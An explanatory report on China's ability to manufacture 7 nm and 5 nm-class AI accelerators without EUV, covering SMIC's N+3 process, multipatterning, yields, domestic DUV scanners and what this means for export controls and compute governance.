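# China's capacity to make 7 nm and 5 nm AI chips, and what it means for export controls and compute governance

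## What an AI accelerator is made of, and what "7 nm" and "5 nm" mean

An AI accelerator is a processor for the arithmetic that trains and runs AI models, mainly multiplying very large tables of numbers. The American company Nvidia designs the best-selling ones, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them. China has its own designers, led by Huawei, and its own chip manufacturers, led by Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC). The United States and its allies use export controls to withhold the best chipmaking machines, advanced memory and the strongest finished accelerators from China. How many accelerators China can make for itself became a more pressing question in February 2026, when Nikkei Asia's *China aims for fivefold increase in advanced chip output* reported a government-backed drive to multiply production at the "7 nm" and "5 nm" level.

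Governments care about this hardware because it is the part of AI that they can most easily count and withhold. A trained model is a file that anyone who has it can copy, whereas accelerators are physical goods. Training a leading model takes tens of thousands of them, in buildings that draw a conspicuous amount of power, and only a handful of companies can make the parts. A state with influence over those companies can limit who gets computing power, or at least find out who has it. Compute governance means using control over, or knowledge of, computing hardware to shape who develops AI and how. Export controls are its bluntest tool. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, they are central to US policy because chips and chipmaking equipment determine how much computing power each country can field. Export controls become less effective as the target country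 learns to make the hardware itself.

### From design to server

HiSilicon, Huawei's chip design arm, designs the Ascend accelerators and the Kirin processors in Huawei's phones. Cambricon, a core supplier to Alibaba's cloud business, is the most prominent of several smaller Chinese designers. A designer without a factory sends its plans to a foundry, a company that makes chips designed by others. TSMC is the largest foundry, and Nikkei Asia ranks SMIC third in the world, behind TSMC and Samsung. Hua Hong, China's second-largest foundry, used to make only older, simpler chips, but it has now joined the effort to make advanced ones under pressure from central and local governments. Ahmad and Wagner (2026), in *Is SMIC N+3’s Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A’s?*, say that SMIC is licensing its two most advanced processes to Hua Hong at the government's direction rather than by choice.

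The foundry starts with a wafer, a disc of silicon that is 300 mm across in advanced factories. Machines build up the chip in layers by depositing thin films on the wafer, printing patterns on them and etching the patterns. The printing step is called lithography. Light projects a mask's pattern onto a light-sensitive coating, and a shorter wavelength can print finer lines in a single exposure. The deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines used for advanced chips use 193 nm light, while extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use 13.5 nm light. The EUV machines come from ASML, a Dutch company, and SMIC cannot get them. SMIC instead prints its finest layers with DUV machines and multipatterning, which builds up one layer through several steps.

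Saws then cut the finished wafer into dies, individual pieces of patterned silicon. A die cannot be much larger than 850 mm², so designers who want more computing power put several dies in one package. Nvidia's Blackwell accelerator joins two dies of roughly the maximum size. Huawei's main accelerator for 2026, the Ascend 950, has two dies of about 400 mm² each.

The logic die, which does the computing, sits idle when data reaches it too slowly. Accelerators therefore use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is made of stacked memory dies placed right beside the logic die. Nvidia buys its HBM from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and from Micron in the United States. China's largest memory maker, CXMT, and a smaller Chinese company, XMC, are only beginning to produce HBM in volume.

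Advanced packaging joins the logic dies and memory stacks into one device. They sit side by side on an interposer, usually a slice of silicon with very dense copper wiring, because an ordinary circuit board has no room for the thousands of connections between them. TSMC's technology for this is called CoWoS. China's packaging companies, including JCET, Tongfu and Huatian, have decades of experience assembling chips for other firms, and Epoch AI considers packaging a relative strength of Chinese industry.

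The last component is the server. Nvidia's current system links 72 accelerators in a single rack. Huawei tries to make up for its weaker accelerators by linking 384 of them across 16 racks in its CloudMatrix 384.

The American-allied and Chinese supply chains overlap. Analysts who took apart the Ascend 910C, Huawei's leading accelerator of 2025, found logic dies from TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix. A chip with a Huawei label was therefore not necessarily made in China, and sales of Ascend chips up to 2025 are a poor guide to what SMIC and CXMT could make on their own.

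### Node names are labels

A process node is a generation of chip manufacturing, and the industry names each one after a length. That length once roughly matched a real feature of the transistor, but it no longer measures any one feature. Ahmad and Wagner, of the research firm SemiAnalysis, cut open a Kirin 9030 phone processor made on N+3, SMIC's most advanced process. Under an electron microscope, they found that the transistor gates repeat every 57 nm and the finest wires every 32.5 nm. TSMC's N6, an improved version of its 7 nm process, has the same gate spacing. A process can also get a smaller number in its name without being a new generation. In its annual report for 2025, TSMC describes its 4 nm process as an enhanced version of its 5 nm one.

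Comparing one physical dimension does not help much either. The finest wires on SMIC's N+3 are closer together than those on Intel's newest laptop processors, for which Ahmad and Wagner give a spacing of 36 nm. Intel makes those processors on a process called 18A (for 18 ångströms, or 1.8 nm). Yet N+3 fits 38% fewer transistors into a given area than the densest version of 18A.

That count, called transistor density, is the fairest simple way to compare processes. Ahmad and Wagner calculate it from the area of two standard circuit blocks, weighting a basic logic gate at 60% and a flip-flop, a circuit that stores one bit, at 40%. The table combines their figures with Epoch AI's for N3P, the TSMC process used for Nvidia's new Rubin accelerators.

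| Process | Maker | Million transistors per mm² |
|---|---|---|
| N6 (7 nm family) | TSMC | 107.7 |
| N+3 | SMIC | 113.4 |
| N5 (5 nm family) | TSMC | about 138 |
| N3P (3 nm family) | TSMC | about 224 |

China's best process in mass production thus has about half the density of the process behind Nvidia's newest chips. This comparison is valid only if companies calculate density in the same way, which they do not. Huawei's roadmap starts at 155 million transistors per square millimetre for its 2025 phone chip, over a third more than the teardown found for N+3.

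Analysts label SMIC's N+3 process both 7 nm and 5 nm. Nikkei Asia describes it as an enhanced 7 nm process intended to perform like a 5 nm one, and Ahmad and Wagner call it third-generation 7 nm. A separate teardown, TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed*, found it significantly less scaled than the leading commercial 5 nm processes. Its density fits the 7 nm label better, since it is 5% denser than TSMC's N6 and some 18% less dense than N5. SMIC's public statements don't resolve the question, because the company does not describe any of its plants as "advanced". One analyst may therefore count a wafer as 7 nm while another counts the same wafer as 5 nm, so anyone using an estimate of China's "5 nm" output needs to check whether it includes N+3.

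Density also doesn't determine how fast a chip runs or how much power it draws. The strongest processor core in Huawei's Kirin 9030 draws 4.5 W, while Apple's low-power core does 20% more integer work on 1 W. Ahmad and Wagner attribute this gap partly to SMIC's process and partly to Huawei's core designs.

China's most advanced processes are 7 nm and 5 nm, behind the world frontier of 3 nm and 2 nm. TSMC began mass production at 2 nm in the last quarter of 2025 and planned to have five 2 nm factories ramping up during 2026, according to TechNode's *TSMC accelerates 2nm expansion as AI demand surges* (2026). In the third quarter of 2026, 2 nm chips brought in 8% of its wafer revenue and 3 nm chips 33%, as 黃偉柏 (2026) reported in *台積電財報》Q3稅後純益達7,630億、EPS 29.43元 2奈米營收占比來到8%*. Huawei has had a 5 nm chip before, the Kirin 9000, which TSMC made on its N5 process until export controls ended that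 business in late 2020. When Huawei returned to chips of its own in 2023, it had to use SMIC's N+2, a 7 nm-class process.

Older nodes are still useful. TSMC earned another 28% of its wafer revenue from 5 nm and 10% from 7 nm in the same quarter, and Nvidia's H100, the accelerator commonly used as a yardstick for computing power, is made on a process in the 5 nm family.

### Capacity, output and working chips

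The usual measure of a chip factory's capacity is wafer starts per month (wspm), the number of wafers it begins to process each month. For scale, TrendForce, a market research firm, cited a Taiwanese newspaper's estimate that TSMC's 3 nm output would reach around 160,000 wafers a month in 2026.

SMIC's wafer figures are easy to misread because of the unit they use. Its *Announcement of 2025 Annual Results* (2026) gives all quantities in 8-inch equivalents, counting each 12-inch (300 mm) wafer as 2.25. In the third quarter of 2026, SMIC had a monthly capacity of 1.117 million 8-inch equivalents, according to 凤凰网's *中芯国际三季度收入毛利率超指引，净利润环比下降10.6%* (2026). That is about 496,000 wafers of 300 mm. Most of this capacity must serve older chips, since Nikkei Asia's sources put the whole country's advanced output at under 20,000 wafers early in the year.

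Capacity is how much the installed machines could process, output is how much they do process, and the utilisation rate is output divided by capacity. SMIC's utilisation rate was 97.3% in the third quarter of 2026. The rate can exceed 100% because rated capacity is an estimate. Hua Hong's was nearly 103% in the second quarter, according to Global Times' *Chinese chip giant SMIC's Q2 net profit jumps nearly 262%* (2026). Capacity and output are therefore close for each company as a whole. But an advanced line could be half idle without lowering the company-wide average much, because advanced wafers are such a small part of the total.

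News reports often switch between output and capacity. Nikkei Asia's article describes China's nearer-term goal of 100,000 wafers as "output" and its goal of 500,000 by 2030 as "capacity". It doesn't say what period either figure covers, though the industry usually counts wafers per month.

Yield is the share of dies on a processed wafer that work. If defects land at random, with an average of *D* per unit of area, the share of dies of area *A* with no defects is e^(−*DA*). Yield therefore falls exponentially as die area increases, so defects reduce it far more for accelerators, which have large dies, than for phone chips. In an example from Epoch AI, if 70% of the 137 mm² dies for a Kirin phone processor work, the same defect density would leave only 12% of 800 mm² dies intact.

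By the same formula, the Ascend 910C's two logic dies, at about 665 mm² each, would yield around 18%, and the Ascend 950's 400 mm² dies would yield around 35%. These figures are not estimates of SMIC's real yields, because the starting figure of 70% is an assumption and manufacturers can often rescue a flawed die by switching off the damaged part. They show why a company moving production from TSMC to a less mature process would want smaller dies, which is Epoch AI's explanation for Huawei's change of design.

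Packaging causes further losses. One faulty connection can spoil a device that already holds good logic dies and expensive memory, so yield applies to finished packages as well as to dies. Production time also limits annual output. In its model of memory supply, Epoch AI allows five months from the start of a wafer to the finished chip, so capacity added late in a year contributes almost nothing to that year's accelerators.

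Finished accelerators differ so much in speed that counting them is misleading, so analysts convert them into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s that would have the same peak arithmetic speed. Epoch AI divides a chip's peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic by the H100's 1,979 trillion operations per second. By this measure, the Ascend 950DT, at about 1,000 trillion, counts as about half an H100, and the average Nvidia accelerator of 2026 counts as nearly four.

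The conversion covers only arithmetic, not memory or software. Huawei sells the Ascend 950 in two versions that have the same logic dies and therefore the same score. The 950DT can move 4 terabytes of data a second to and from its memory, while the cheaper 950PR can move only 1.6. This makes the 950PR much slower at generating text, because the chip has to read the model's parameters from memory repeatedly.

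## How SMIC makes 7 nm and 5 nm-class chips without EUV

A lithography machine, or scanner, can print only so fine a pattern in one exposure. Engineers work out the limit with the Rayleigh criterion:

smallest half-pitch = *k*₁ × wavelength / numerical aperture

The pitch of a layer is the distance from one line to the next, and half of it is roughly the width of a line. The numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the lens can gather. The factor *k*₁ covers everything else about the process, from the mask to the light-sensitive coating, and has a physical minimum of 0.25, according to SemiAnalysis.

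The best DUV scanners are immersion machines, which hold a layer of water between the lens and the wafer to raise the numerical aperture to 1.35. With 193 nm light, the smallest half-pitch is 0.25 × 193 / 1.35, or about 36 nm, which means a pitch of about 71 nm. Factories need some margin, so in practice they stop at about 80 nm. An EUV scanner has a numerical aperture of only 0.33, but it uses 13.5 nm light, so the same formula gives a half-pitch of about 10 nm and a pitch of about 20 nm. TSMC's 5 nm process has a minimum wire pitch of 28 nm, which is above the limit for a single EUV exposure.

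N+3's finest wires have a pitch of 32.5 nm. To print them in one DUV exposure, SMIC would need a *k*₁ of 0.11, less than half the physical minimum. Higher up in the chip, Ahmad and Wagner measured coarser wires with pitches of 80 to 82 nm, which is right at the limit of a single exposure, so anything much finer needs multipatterning.

### Printing one layer in several steps

The most direct method is to repeat lithography and etching. The factory prints every other line, etches those lines into the wafer, applies a fresh coating and prints the remaining lines in the gaps. Engineers call this litho-etch-litho-etch, or LELE, and a version with four rounds LE4. Each round needs its own mask, which the scanner has to align with the lines already on the wafer. At a 40 nm pitch, the gaps between lines should all be about 20 nm. If the second set of lines lands 3 nm to one side, the gaps alternate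 between 17 and 23 nm.

Self-aligned double patterning (SADP) avoids that error with a trick of chemistry:

1. The scanner prints temporary lines, called mandrels, at twice the final pitch.
2. A deposition machine coats them with a thin film of even thickness.
3. An etching machine removes the film from the flat surfaces and leaves it standing on the two sides of each mandrel.
4. A further etch removes the mandrels. The strips of film that remain, called spacers, are twice as numerous as the mandrels and serve as the pattern for etching the layer below.

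The thickness of the film sets the spacing, so the lines need no second alignment. Self-aligned quadruple patterning (SAQP) uses the spacers as new mandrels and repeats the deposition and etching, which divides the original pitch by four.

N+3 uses both SADP and SAQP. Ahmad and Wagner deduced that SMIC prints mandrels 128 nm apart to make the transistors' fins, the thin ridges of silicon that carry current, at a pitch of 32 nm. They found signs of SADP in the second and third wiring layers, at 38 and 40 nm, and of SAQP in the lowest one. SADP wouldn't work for the lowest layer because its 32.5 nm pitch would require mandrels 65 nm apart, which is below the 71 nm limit.

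| Method | Exposures for one layer | Other added steps | Finest pitch with immersion DUV (physical limit) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single exposure | 1 | none | 71 nm |
| LELE | 2 | one more etch | 36 nm |
| SADP | 1, plus cuts | one round of deposition and etching | 36 nm |
| SAQP | 1, plus cuts | two rounds of deposition and etching | 18 nm |

The "cuts" in the table are the main weakness of the self-aligned methods. Spacers produce long parallel lines, but a circuit needs short separate wires, so the factory must cut the lines using more masks and exposures. Those masks need accurate alignment, so the alignment problem that SADP removed returns in another form. Small errors in the mandrels or the film also repeat across the chip. On N+3, the narrow wires in the lowest layer alternate in width between 21.5 and 24 nm.

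### Fewer good wafers from each scanner

Each added step keeps a wafer in the factory longer and adds another chance for a stray particle or an uneven etch to ruin a die. Both effects reduce the number of working chips a factory gets from its scanners, the machines SMIC would find hardest to replace.

*China AI & Semiconductors Rise* (Patel, Ahmad and Xie, 2023) estimates that SMIC's 7 nm process has over 60 lithography layers. It assumes that an immersion scanner makes about 165 wafer exposures an hour, half the speed ASML advertises. Running nonstop, a scanner would make about 119,000 exposures in a 30-day month, enough for roughly 2,000 wafers at 60 exposures each. If a denser process needed 80 exposures per wafer, the same scanner would finish only about 1,500 wafers. If yield also fell from 60% to 45%, the number of working dies would fall by 44%, because the two losses multiply.

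Estimates of the financial cost vary more. Patel and colleagues estimated that running a 5 nm process without EUV would raise lithography costs by 55 to 60%. Since lithography is only about 30% of the cost of processing a wafer, the whole wafer would cost about 20% more, before counting extra defects. By contrast, an analysis on SemiWiki, a chip-industry forum and news site, estimates that two DUV exposures cost much less than one EUV exposure and use half the energy. It also estimates that SADP uses about two-thirds of the energy of an EUV exposure, and even LE4 uses just under 85%.

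These figures are at least partly compatible, because a DUV layer can be cheap to make even when the finished chip is expensive. The SemiWiki comparison covers a single layer and the running of the machines, and EUV scanners are very expensive to buy and power. It does not count the good dies lost to misalignment and defects over dozens of layers. Tom's Hardware's *China bets on DUV as EUV blockade reshapes chipmaking* says an advanced chip costs more to make in Shanghai than in Taiwan because of those losses and the more sophisticated etching and measuring equipment needed to contain them.

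### From N+1 to N+3

TSMC began making 7 nm chips without EUV in 2018, before SMIC did. Patel and colleagues note that TSMC reached over 100,000 wafers a month at very high yields with ASML's 1980i, which belongs to the same family of immersion scanners that SMIC uses. SMIC's leader in process development, Liang Mong Song, had worked at TSMC and Samsung and brought engineers with him.

SMIC labels its processes N+1, N+2 and N+3, counting up from its 14 nm generation. SemiAnalysis reported in 2022 that SMIC was shipping N+1 chips, and classed them as 7 nm. N+2 became widely known a year later, when Huawei launched the Mate 60 Pro phone with a Kirin 9000S processor made on it. Patel and colleagues judged N+2 a true 7 nm process by density. In December 2025, TechInsights identified N+3 in the Kirin 9030 processor used in Huawei's Mate 80 phones.

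The table below compares SMIC's process generations using Ahmad and Wagner's measurements. The N+2 pitches are calculated from the percentage changes they give, and the N+4 column is their projection of SMIC's next process.

| Dimension (nm, unless stated) | N+2 | N+3 | TSMC N6 | N+4 (projected) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Height of a standard circuit cell | 252 | 228 | 240 | 198 |
| Gate pitch | 63 | 57 | 57 | 54 |
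| Lowest wiring layer | 40 | 32.5 | about 40 | not given |
| Second wiring layer | 42 | 38 | 57 | 36 or 54 |
| Third wiring layer | 42 | 40 | about 40 | about 35 |
| Density (million transistors per mm²) | not given | 113.4 | 107.7 | 137.8 |

Between N+2 and N+3, the area of a basic cell shrank by about 18%, partly through finer printing, especially in the lowest wiring layer, and partly through more efficient layout. In N+3, the electrical contact for a transistor's gate is directly above the transistor, while in TSMC's N6 it is off to the side. SMIC's fins are also taller and narrower than TSMC's, which improves control of the current but makes them harder to manufacture. To reach N6's density, SMIC used quadruple patterning in places where TSMC needed only double patterning.

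The Ascend 950 is the test of whether N+3 works for AI chips. In *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (March 2026), TechInsights called N+3 good enough for a phone processor but not viable for data-centre chips, because a new DUV process would yield too few of the much larger dies. According to Epoch AI, however, Huawei was already mass-producing one version of the Ascend 950 in the first quarter of 2026, with logic dies that SMIC makes on N+3. Huawei's switch to smaller dies for this chip probably helped. Both accounts could be true, since a company that can't buy from TSMC may accept yields too low for a normal business.

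### What outsiders know about yields

There is very little hard evidence on SMIC's yields. For N+2, Patel and colleagues reported a defect density of about 0.14, presumably per square centimetre, the usual unit. At that rate, around 80% of phone-sized dies would be free of defects. Patel and colleagues called the figure hearsay from contacts in China, but thought it more plausible than the 10% yield that some commentators were quoting. Their reasons were indirect. TechInsights' images of the chip showed clean, uniform structures, and Mate 60 phones varied little in speed, which suggests that Huawei wasn't lowering its standards to use bad chips. By the same estimate, TSMC's N5 and N6 had about half the defect density of N+2.

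Analysts have offered expectations about N+3's yield rather than measurements. TechInsights' Rajesh Krishnamurthy, quoted by 3DTested, expected "significant yield challenges" because SMIC had shrunk its wire pitch so far with DUV. Taiwan's Commercial Times raised the same concern months before the chip appeared, according to TrendForce's *Huawei's Ascend 920 Reportedly Set for 2H25* (2025). That is a sound inference from the process, but it does not provide a yield figure, so estimates of China's accelerator output that depend on a precise N+3 yield rely on a guess.

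### Is N+3 a 5 nm process?

People were using the "5 nm" label well before anyone had cut open a chip. In 2023, Patel and colleagues forecast that N+3 would exceed 130 million transistors per square millimetre and appear in a product in 2025 or 2026. A figure of 125 million then spread online, and SemiWiki traced it to a post on the Chinese social network Weibo in March 2025. When Huawei announced a 5 nm capability that spring, Hutcheson wrote in *Huawei announces 5nm* (2025) that the real question was how equivalent it was to Western 5 nm.

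N+3 arrived on schedule, but the density measured in the teardown is 9% below the Weibo figure and 13% below the 2023 forecast. Its finest wires are also further apart than those in TSMC's 5 nm process, which are spaced at 28 nm. The closest earlier estimate came from Commercial Times, which reported in April 2025 that N+3 was about as dense as TSMC's 6 nm process.

People in the Chinese industry tend to defend the label by pointing to performance. Xie Zhifeng, a co-founder of SMIC, said that Chinese logic chips deliver performance equivalent to 7 nm and 5 nm, and that system performance matters more than how a company makes the chip, according to ChinaTechNews's *Semiconductor Companies Focus on System Performance* (2026). System performance is a reasonable way to judge a server but a poor way to judge a manufacturing process, because better circuit design or more chips can produce the same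 performance on an older process.

SMIC's N+4 process would have real 5 nm density. Ahmad and Wagner estimate that it could match TSMC's N5 if SMIC made the cells shorter and placed the gates slightly closer together. The third wiring layer would then need quadruple patterning, and the second probably would too. They consider each change plausible on its own, but expect the combination to take longer and cost more than the step from N+2 to N+3. Epoch AI expects Huawei to use N+4 for the Ascend 970, due in late 2028.

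### China's own DUV scanners

SMIC has so far made its advanced chips with foreign scanners. *Breakthroughs or Boasts?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, attributes China's 7 nm chips to DUV machines that Chinese companies bought from the Dutch firm ASML and stockpiled before export restrictions took effect. Domestic scanners would let SMIC expand without Dutch permission.

China's oldest lithography company, Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE), built a prototype of a 90 nm machine in 2011 but has sold practically none, according to *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* (Low, Turner and Dean, 2026). A younger firm, Yuliangsheng, has moved faster, and SMIC began testing its immersion scanner in 2025. Yuliangsheng belongs to SiCarrier, a toolmaker spun out of Huawei. *Huawei orchestrates China's DUV lithography push to cut reliance on ASML* (Li, 2026) describes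 Huawei as the central organiser of the effort, backing suppliers of critical parts and connecting them with SMIC.

In July 2026 the programme moved from testing to small-scale production, as The Information first reported in *China Begins Mass Production of Homegrown DUV Chip Tools*. Reuters identified the manufacturer as Shanghai Aishengna, a state-owned company that has absorbed teams from SMEE and Yuliangsheng. In a story carried by The Straits Times, *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026), Reuters reported planned output of about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027, with SMIC, Hua Hong and CXMT among the first customers. Aishengna had delivered the first five for trials in chip factories by the end of July, according to DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026).

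With multipatterning, these scanners, which the trade press calls "28 nm" machines, can make 7 nm-class chips. TrendForce cites a Financial Times report that SMIC was testing Yuliangsheng's machine for that purpose. Reliability is the harder problem. JP Morgan analysts, quoted by Reuters, cautioned that a factory needs accurate alignment, speed and consistent results over thousands of wafers, which a handful of new machines has yet to demonstrate. Slashdot carried a report that some critical parts still come from Japan, that delays at Chinese suppliers held back output in 2026, and that qualification could take many months. Volumes are also small. *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026) compares Aishengna's five machines a year with ASML's 130.

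Low and colleagues, writing a month before the July news, used ASML's history to forecast when Chinese scanners would be making 7 nm chips at commercial scale. Their estimates cluster around 2035. They said forecasters should revise their estimates when machines are installed in factories and processing real wafers, rather than in response to announcements. Aishengna's deliveries are an early example, so the forecast should probably move somewhat earlier. How much earlier depends on whether SMIC uses the machines for its critical layers or only for easier ones.

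### The EUV prototype

China also has a prototype EUV machine, but James found no sign that it had made a chip by August 2026. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a team in Shenzhen, including former ASML engineers, had finished the prototype early that year, partly from second-hand ASML components. It generates EUV light. The precision optics are the hardest part to copy, according to StratNews Global's *China's 'Manhattan Project' Targets Semiconductors*. TechSpot's *China may have reverse-engineered an EUV machine* reports that the government wants working chips from the prototype by 2028, but people close to the project consider 2030 more realistic.

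Two months later Langdao Silex, a Shanghai start-up, presented an EUV light source and said that 90% of the components were made in China. The source produces 15 W, according to *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* (Li, 2026), whereas ASML's production machines use hundreds of watts. Weaker light requires longer exposures, so a scanner can process fewer wafers an hour. The company promises a commercial product in three to five years. Specialists interviewed for *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) doubted that China would have a viable EUV scanner within a decade. One of them, Ahn Jin-ho of Hanyang University, suspected that such announcements are partly meant to persuade Washington that its restrictions are futile.

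The dates on offer look contradictory until one notices that they refer to different achievements.

| Source of the date | Achievement | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese government | Working chips from the EUV prototype | 2028 |
| People close to the project | Working chips from the EUV prototype | 2030 |
| Langdao Silex | Commercial EUV light source | 2029 to 2031 |
| Low and colleagues | EUV scanners in large-scale production of 5 nm or better | 2037 to 2039 |

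ASML shipped its first EUV machines in 2006, and commercial production with them began in 2019. Low and colleagues add a similar gap to China's 2025 prototype to get their range. Unlike ASML, China knows which approaches worked, can hire people who built them, and has ample state money. AI may also speed up the research, though Low and colleagues find it hard to estimate by how much. But China lacks suppliers with decades of experience in lenses and lasers, and its companies have barely begun work on the light-sensitive coatings for EUV. Even if China meets its official 2028 target, a few working chips that year would not supply an accelerator factory. Richard Yu, who heads Huawei's consumer business, acknowledged in October 2026 that China still relies on DUV, according to ChinaTechNews's *Huawei Admits China Lacks EUV Hardware* (2026).

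### Can DUV go further if cost is no object?

Some analysts argue that China can keep shrinking its chips with DUV for as long as the state is willing to pay. They are right on line pitch alone, since quadruple patterning can reach a pitch of about 20 nm, finer than any on N+3 or TSMC's 5 nm process. Ahmad and Wagner outline an N+5 that would reach 163.6 million transistors per square millimetre, with the power wiring moved to the back of the wafer. Huawei hopes to go beyond that by stacking layers of logic.

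Most of the experts are sceptical about the economics. SemiAnalysis considers quadruple patterning the limit of what DUV can do at a sensible cost, and the experts in Stokel-Walker's *China can make advanced chips without EUV, but the bill keeps growing* (2026) think further advances are unlikely to be economically viable. Rohmund, an executive at Zeiss, which makes the optics for ASML's scanners, says in Digital Citizen's *Zeiss CEO Says China Needs EUV Tools to Compete* that DUV can sustain China's progress but that China needs EUV to compete. Zeiss has a commercial interest in that conclusion, though the reasoning matches the teardown findings.

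A government that treats chips as a matter of security can accept unprofitable production, but it can less easily overcome a shortage of scanner time. Each move to a denser process uses more exposures per wafer and probably lowers yield, so with a fixed number of scanners China would get better dies but fewer working ones. That may be acceptable for phones or a small number of military chips, but AI accelerators need a lot of silicon, and SMIC could well get more total computing power for them from a mature N+3 than from an early N+4. More scanners would ease the trade-off, but Chinese-made ones will not remove it soon. The Financial Times' sources thought that Yuliangsheng's machine could in theory make 5 nm chips, but at significantly lower yields than at 7 nm.

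## How a factory adds advanced capacity, and what holds it back

SMIC can make more 7 nm-class chips by raising yields on its existing lines or by adding new ones. A new line takes several years if it needs a new building, and usually more than a year even if it doesn't. A line needs many kinds of machine besides scanners, and a shortage of any one kind leaves the others partly idle.

### From building site to finished chips

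The first step is to build a cleanroom, a hall with filtered air, steady temperature and very little vibration, because a speck of dust can ruin a pattern a few dozen nanometres wide. SMIC began building its $7.6 billion Jingcheng factory in Beijing in January 2021 and planned to complete it by 2024, as Yuan reported for the trade news service JW Insights. A company can skip this step if an existing factory has room. SMIC's co-CEO Zhao Haijun said in August 2026 that the company might add equipment this way, according to TrendForce's *China's Top Two Foundries Hit Capacity Crunch* (2026).

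Companies order most tools while the building is going up. Zhao gave the usual waiting times on an earnings call in February 2026, according to the machine transcript in 業績會第一現場's *SMIC Q4 2025 Earnings Live Broadcast*. The highest-priority third of orders arrive in four to five months, ordinary orders in seven to eight, and the lowest-priority ones in 12 to 16. He expected longer waits because memory makers were all ordering at once. By November, he said the whole global equipment supply chain was tight and some delivery dates were uncertain, according to IT之家's *中芯国际赵海军：智能手机和消费电子需求仍较为疲弱* (2026).

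Engineers then connect each machine to its power, gas and vacuum lines and begin qualification. They run test wafers to check that the new machine gives the same results as those already in production, then test the whole process and finally the customer's product. In early 2025 SMIC installed many new machines, but some did not perform well enough, which made yields fluctuate. Zhao expected the effects to last another four to five months, according to gmt8press' *SMIC International* (2025). A mishap during annual maintenance also hurt yields at the time. SMIC's revenue grew by 1.8% that quarter, below its forecast of 6 to 8%.

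Engineers continue to trace defects to particular steps and correct them long after production starts. This process, called yield learning, matters most for large dies. At the defect density used earlier as an example, about 35% of the Ascend 950's 400 mm² dies would work. On a new line with twice that density, only 12% would work, so 10,000 of its wafers would provide as many good dies as 3,500 from the more mature line. One of Nikkei Asia's sources said of SMIC's advanced production that "the key bottleneck is still the quality and quantity of the output."

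These figures suggest that a factory with space already available needs roughly 13 to 26 months from order to first chips. Delivery takes four to 16 months, qualification perhaps four or five, and turning the first wafers into finished accelerators about another five. The qualification estimate is the least reliable because it comes from one bad episode at SMIC, and a company copying a line it already runs might qualify faster.

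### What 10,000 wafers a month cost

SMIC spent $8.1 billion on capital equipment and buildings in 2025 and added about 50,000 wafers per month of 300 mm capacity, or $1.6 billion for every 10,000 wafers per month. For 2026, it planned to spend about the same and add 40,000, or $2 billion for every 10,000. These averages mix old and new nodes and include machines that SMIC has paid for but not yet started using. Zhao said that 80% to 83% of spending on mature lines goes to production equipment.

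Capacity for older processes can cost much less. Hua Hong is building a plant in Wuxi to make 55,000 wafers a month of specialty chips, such as power-management chips and microcontrollers. State investors are paying $834 million for a 20% stake in the plant, according to ChinaTechNews' *Wuxi Pours 6 Billion Yuan into Massive Huahong Chip Expansion* (2026). That values its equity at about $4.2 billion, or under $0.8 billion per 10,000 wspm, excluding any debt.

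SMIC gives no cost for its 7 nm-class lines, but TSMC's spending suggests an upper limit. TSMC plans to invest $60 billion to $64 billion in 2026, with 70 to 80% going to advanced processes, according to TechNode's *TSMC's 2nm monthly capacity to reach 100,000 wafers* (2026). Assuming the advanced share buys 100,000 to 150,000 wafers of new monthly capacity, each 10,000 would cost roughly $3 billion to $5 billion, including EUV machines. A 7 nm-class line without EUV probably costs between SMIC's average and TSMC's figure, so $2 billion to $4 billion for the same capacity is a reasonable guess.

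### How many scanners a line needs

The number of immersion scanners follows from four inputs:

scanners = (wafers per month × exposures per wafer) / (exposures per hour × 720 hours × uptime)

Two of them come from SemiAnalysis's 2023 estimates of about 60 exposures per wafer and 165 exposures an hour. Uptime is the share of the month the scanner is available for work. The table assumes 90%, close to the figure of over 92% that the Chinese scanner maker SMEE gives for its own machines (reported in Ma, 2026, *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates*). SMEE's figure is for "dry" scanners, which have no water under the lens and are simpler to run.

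For 10,000 wspm, the factory has to make 600,000 exposures a month. One scanner makes 165 × 720 × 0.9, or about 107,000. The line therefore needs 5.6 scanners, or six in practice.

| Case | Exposures per wafer | Exposures per hour | Uptime | Scanners per 10,000 wspm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only 40 exposures need immersion | 40 | 165 | 90% | 3.7 |
| Base case | 60 | 165 | 90% | 5.6 |
| Denser process | 80 | 165 | 90% | 7.5 |
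| Base case with an immature scanner | 60 | 80 | 60% | 17.4 |

Every input is an estimate or an assumption. The base case probably overstates how many advanced scanners a factory needs, because the factory can print its coarser layers on older, cheaper ones. Test wafers and repeated exposures increase the number needed. The last row uses invented values for a machine that is half as fast and often out of service, to show how much scanner quality matters.

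China's Aishengna plans to make about 25 scanners in 2026 and 2027. Together they could support about 45,000 wafers a month of 7 nm-class production if they all matched the base case, or about 14,000 if they performed as in the last row. SMIC would also have to share them with Hua Hong and CXMT.

Even in small numbers, these scanners could matter a great deal to China's supply of AI chips if they work well enough for critical layers. Financial analysts have played them down because they hardly threaten ASML. Bank of America estimated that China's full output of the machines for 2027 would reduce ASML's revenue by only 2.4% (박, 2026, *중국 반도체 '새 장정' 7년…DUV 장비 자립 시동*).

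### The scarcest tool sets the limit

Between exposures, a wafer passes through machines that deposit films, etch them, implant atoms, heat the wafer, polish it, clean it and inspect it. As with the scanners, the capacity of each group of machines depends on their number, speed and uptime, and on how many times each wafer visits them. The line's capacity is that of the group with the lowest capacity.

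Six scanners in the base case could handle about 10,700 wafers a month. If the etching machines can handle only 6,000, the line makes 6,000, the scanners sit idle for 44% of their available time, and a seventh scanner would not raise output. Multipatterning makes such imbalances more likely because quadruple patterning adds two rounds of deposition and etching to a layer. A factory that moves to a denser process can therefore run short of etching machines even if it starts no more wafers than before.

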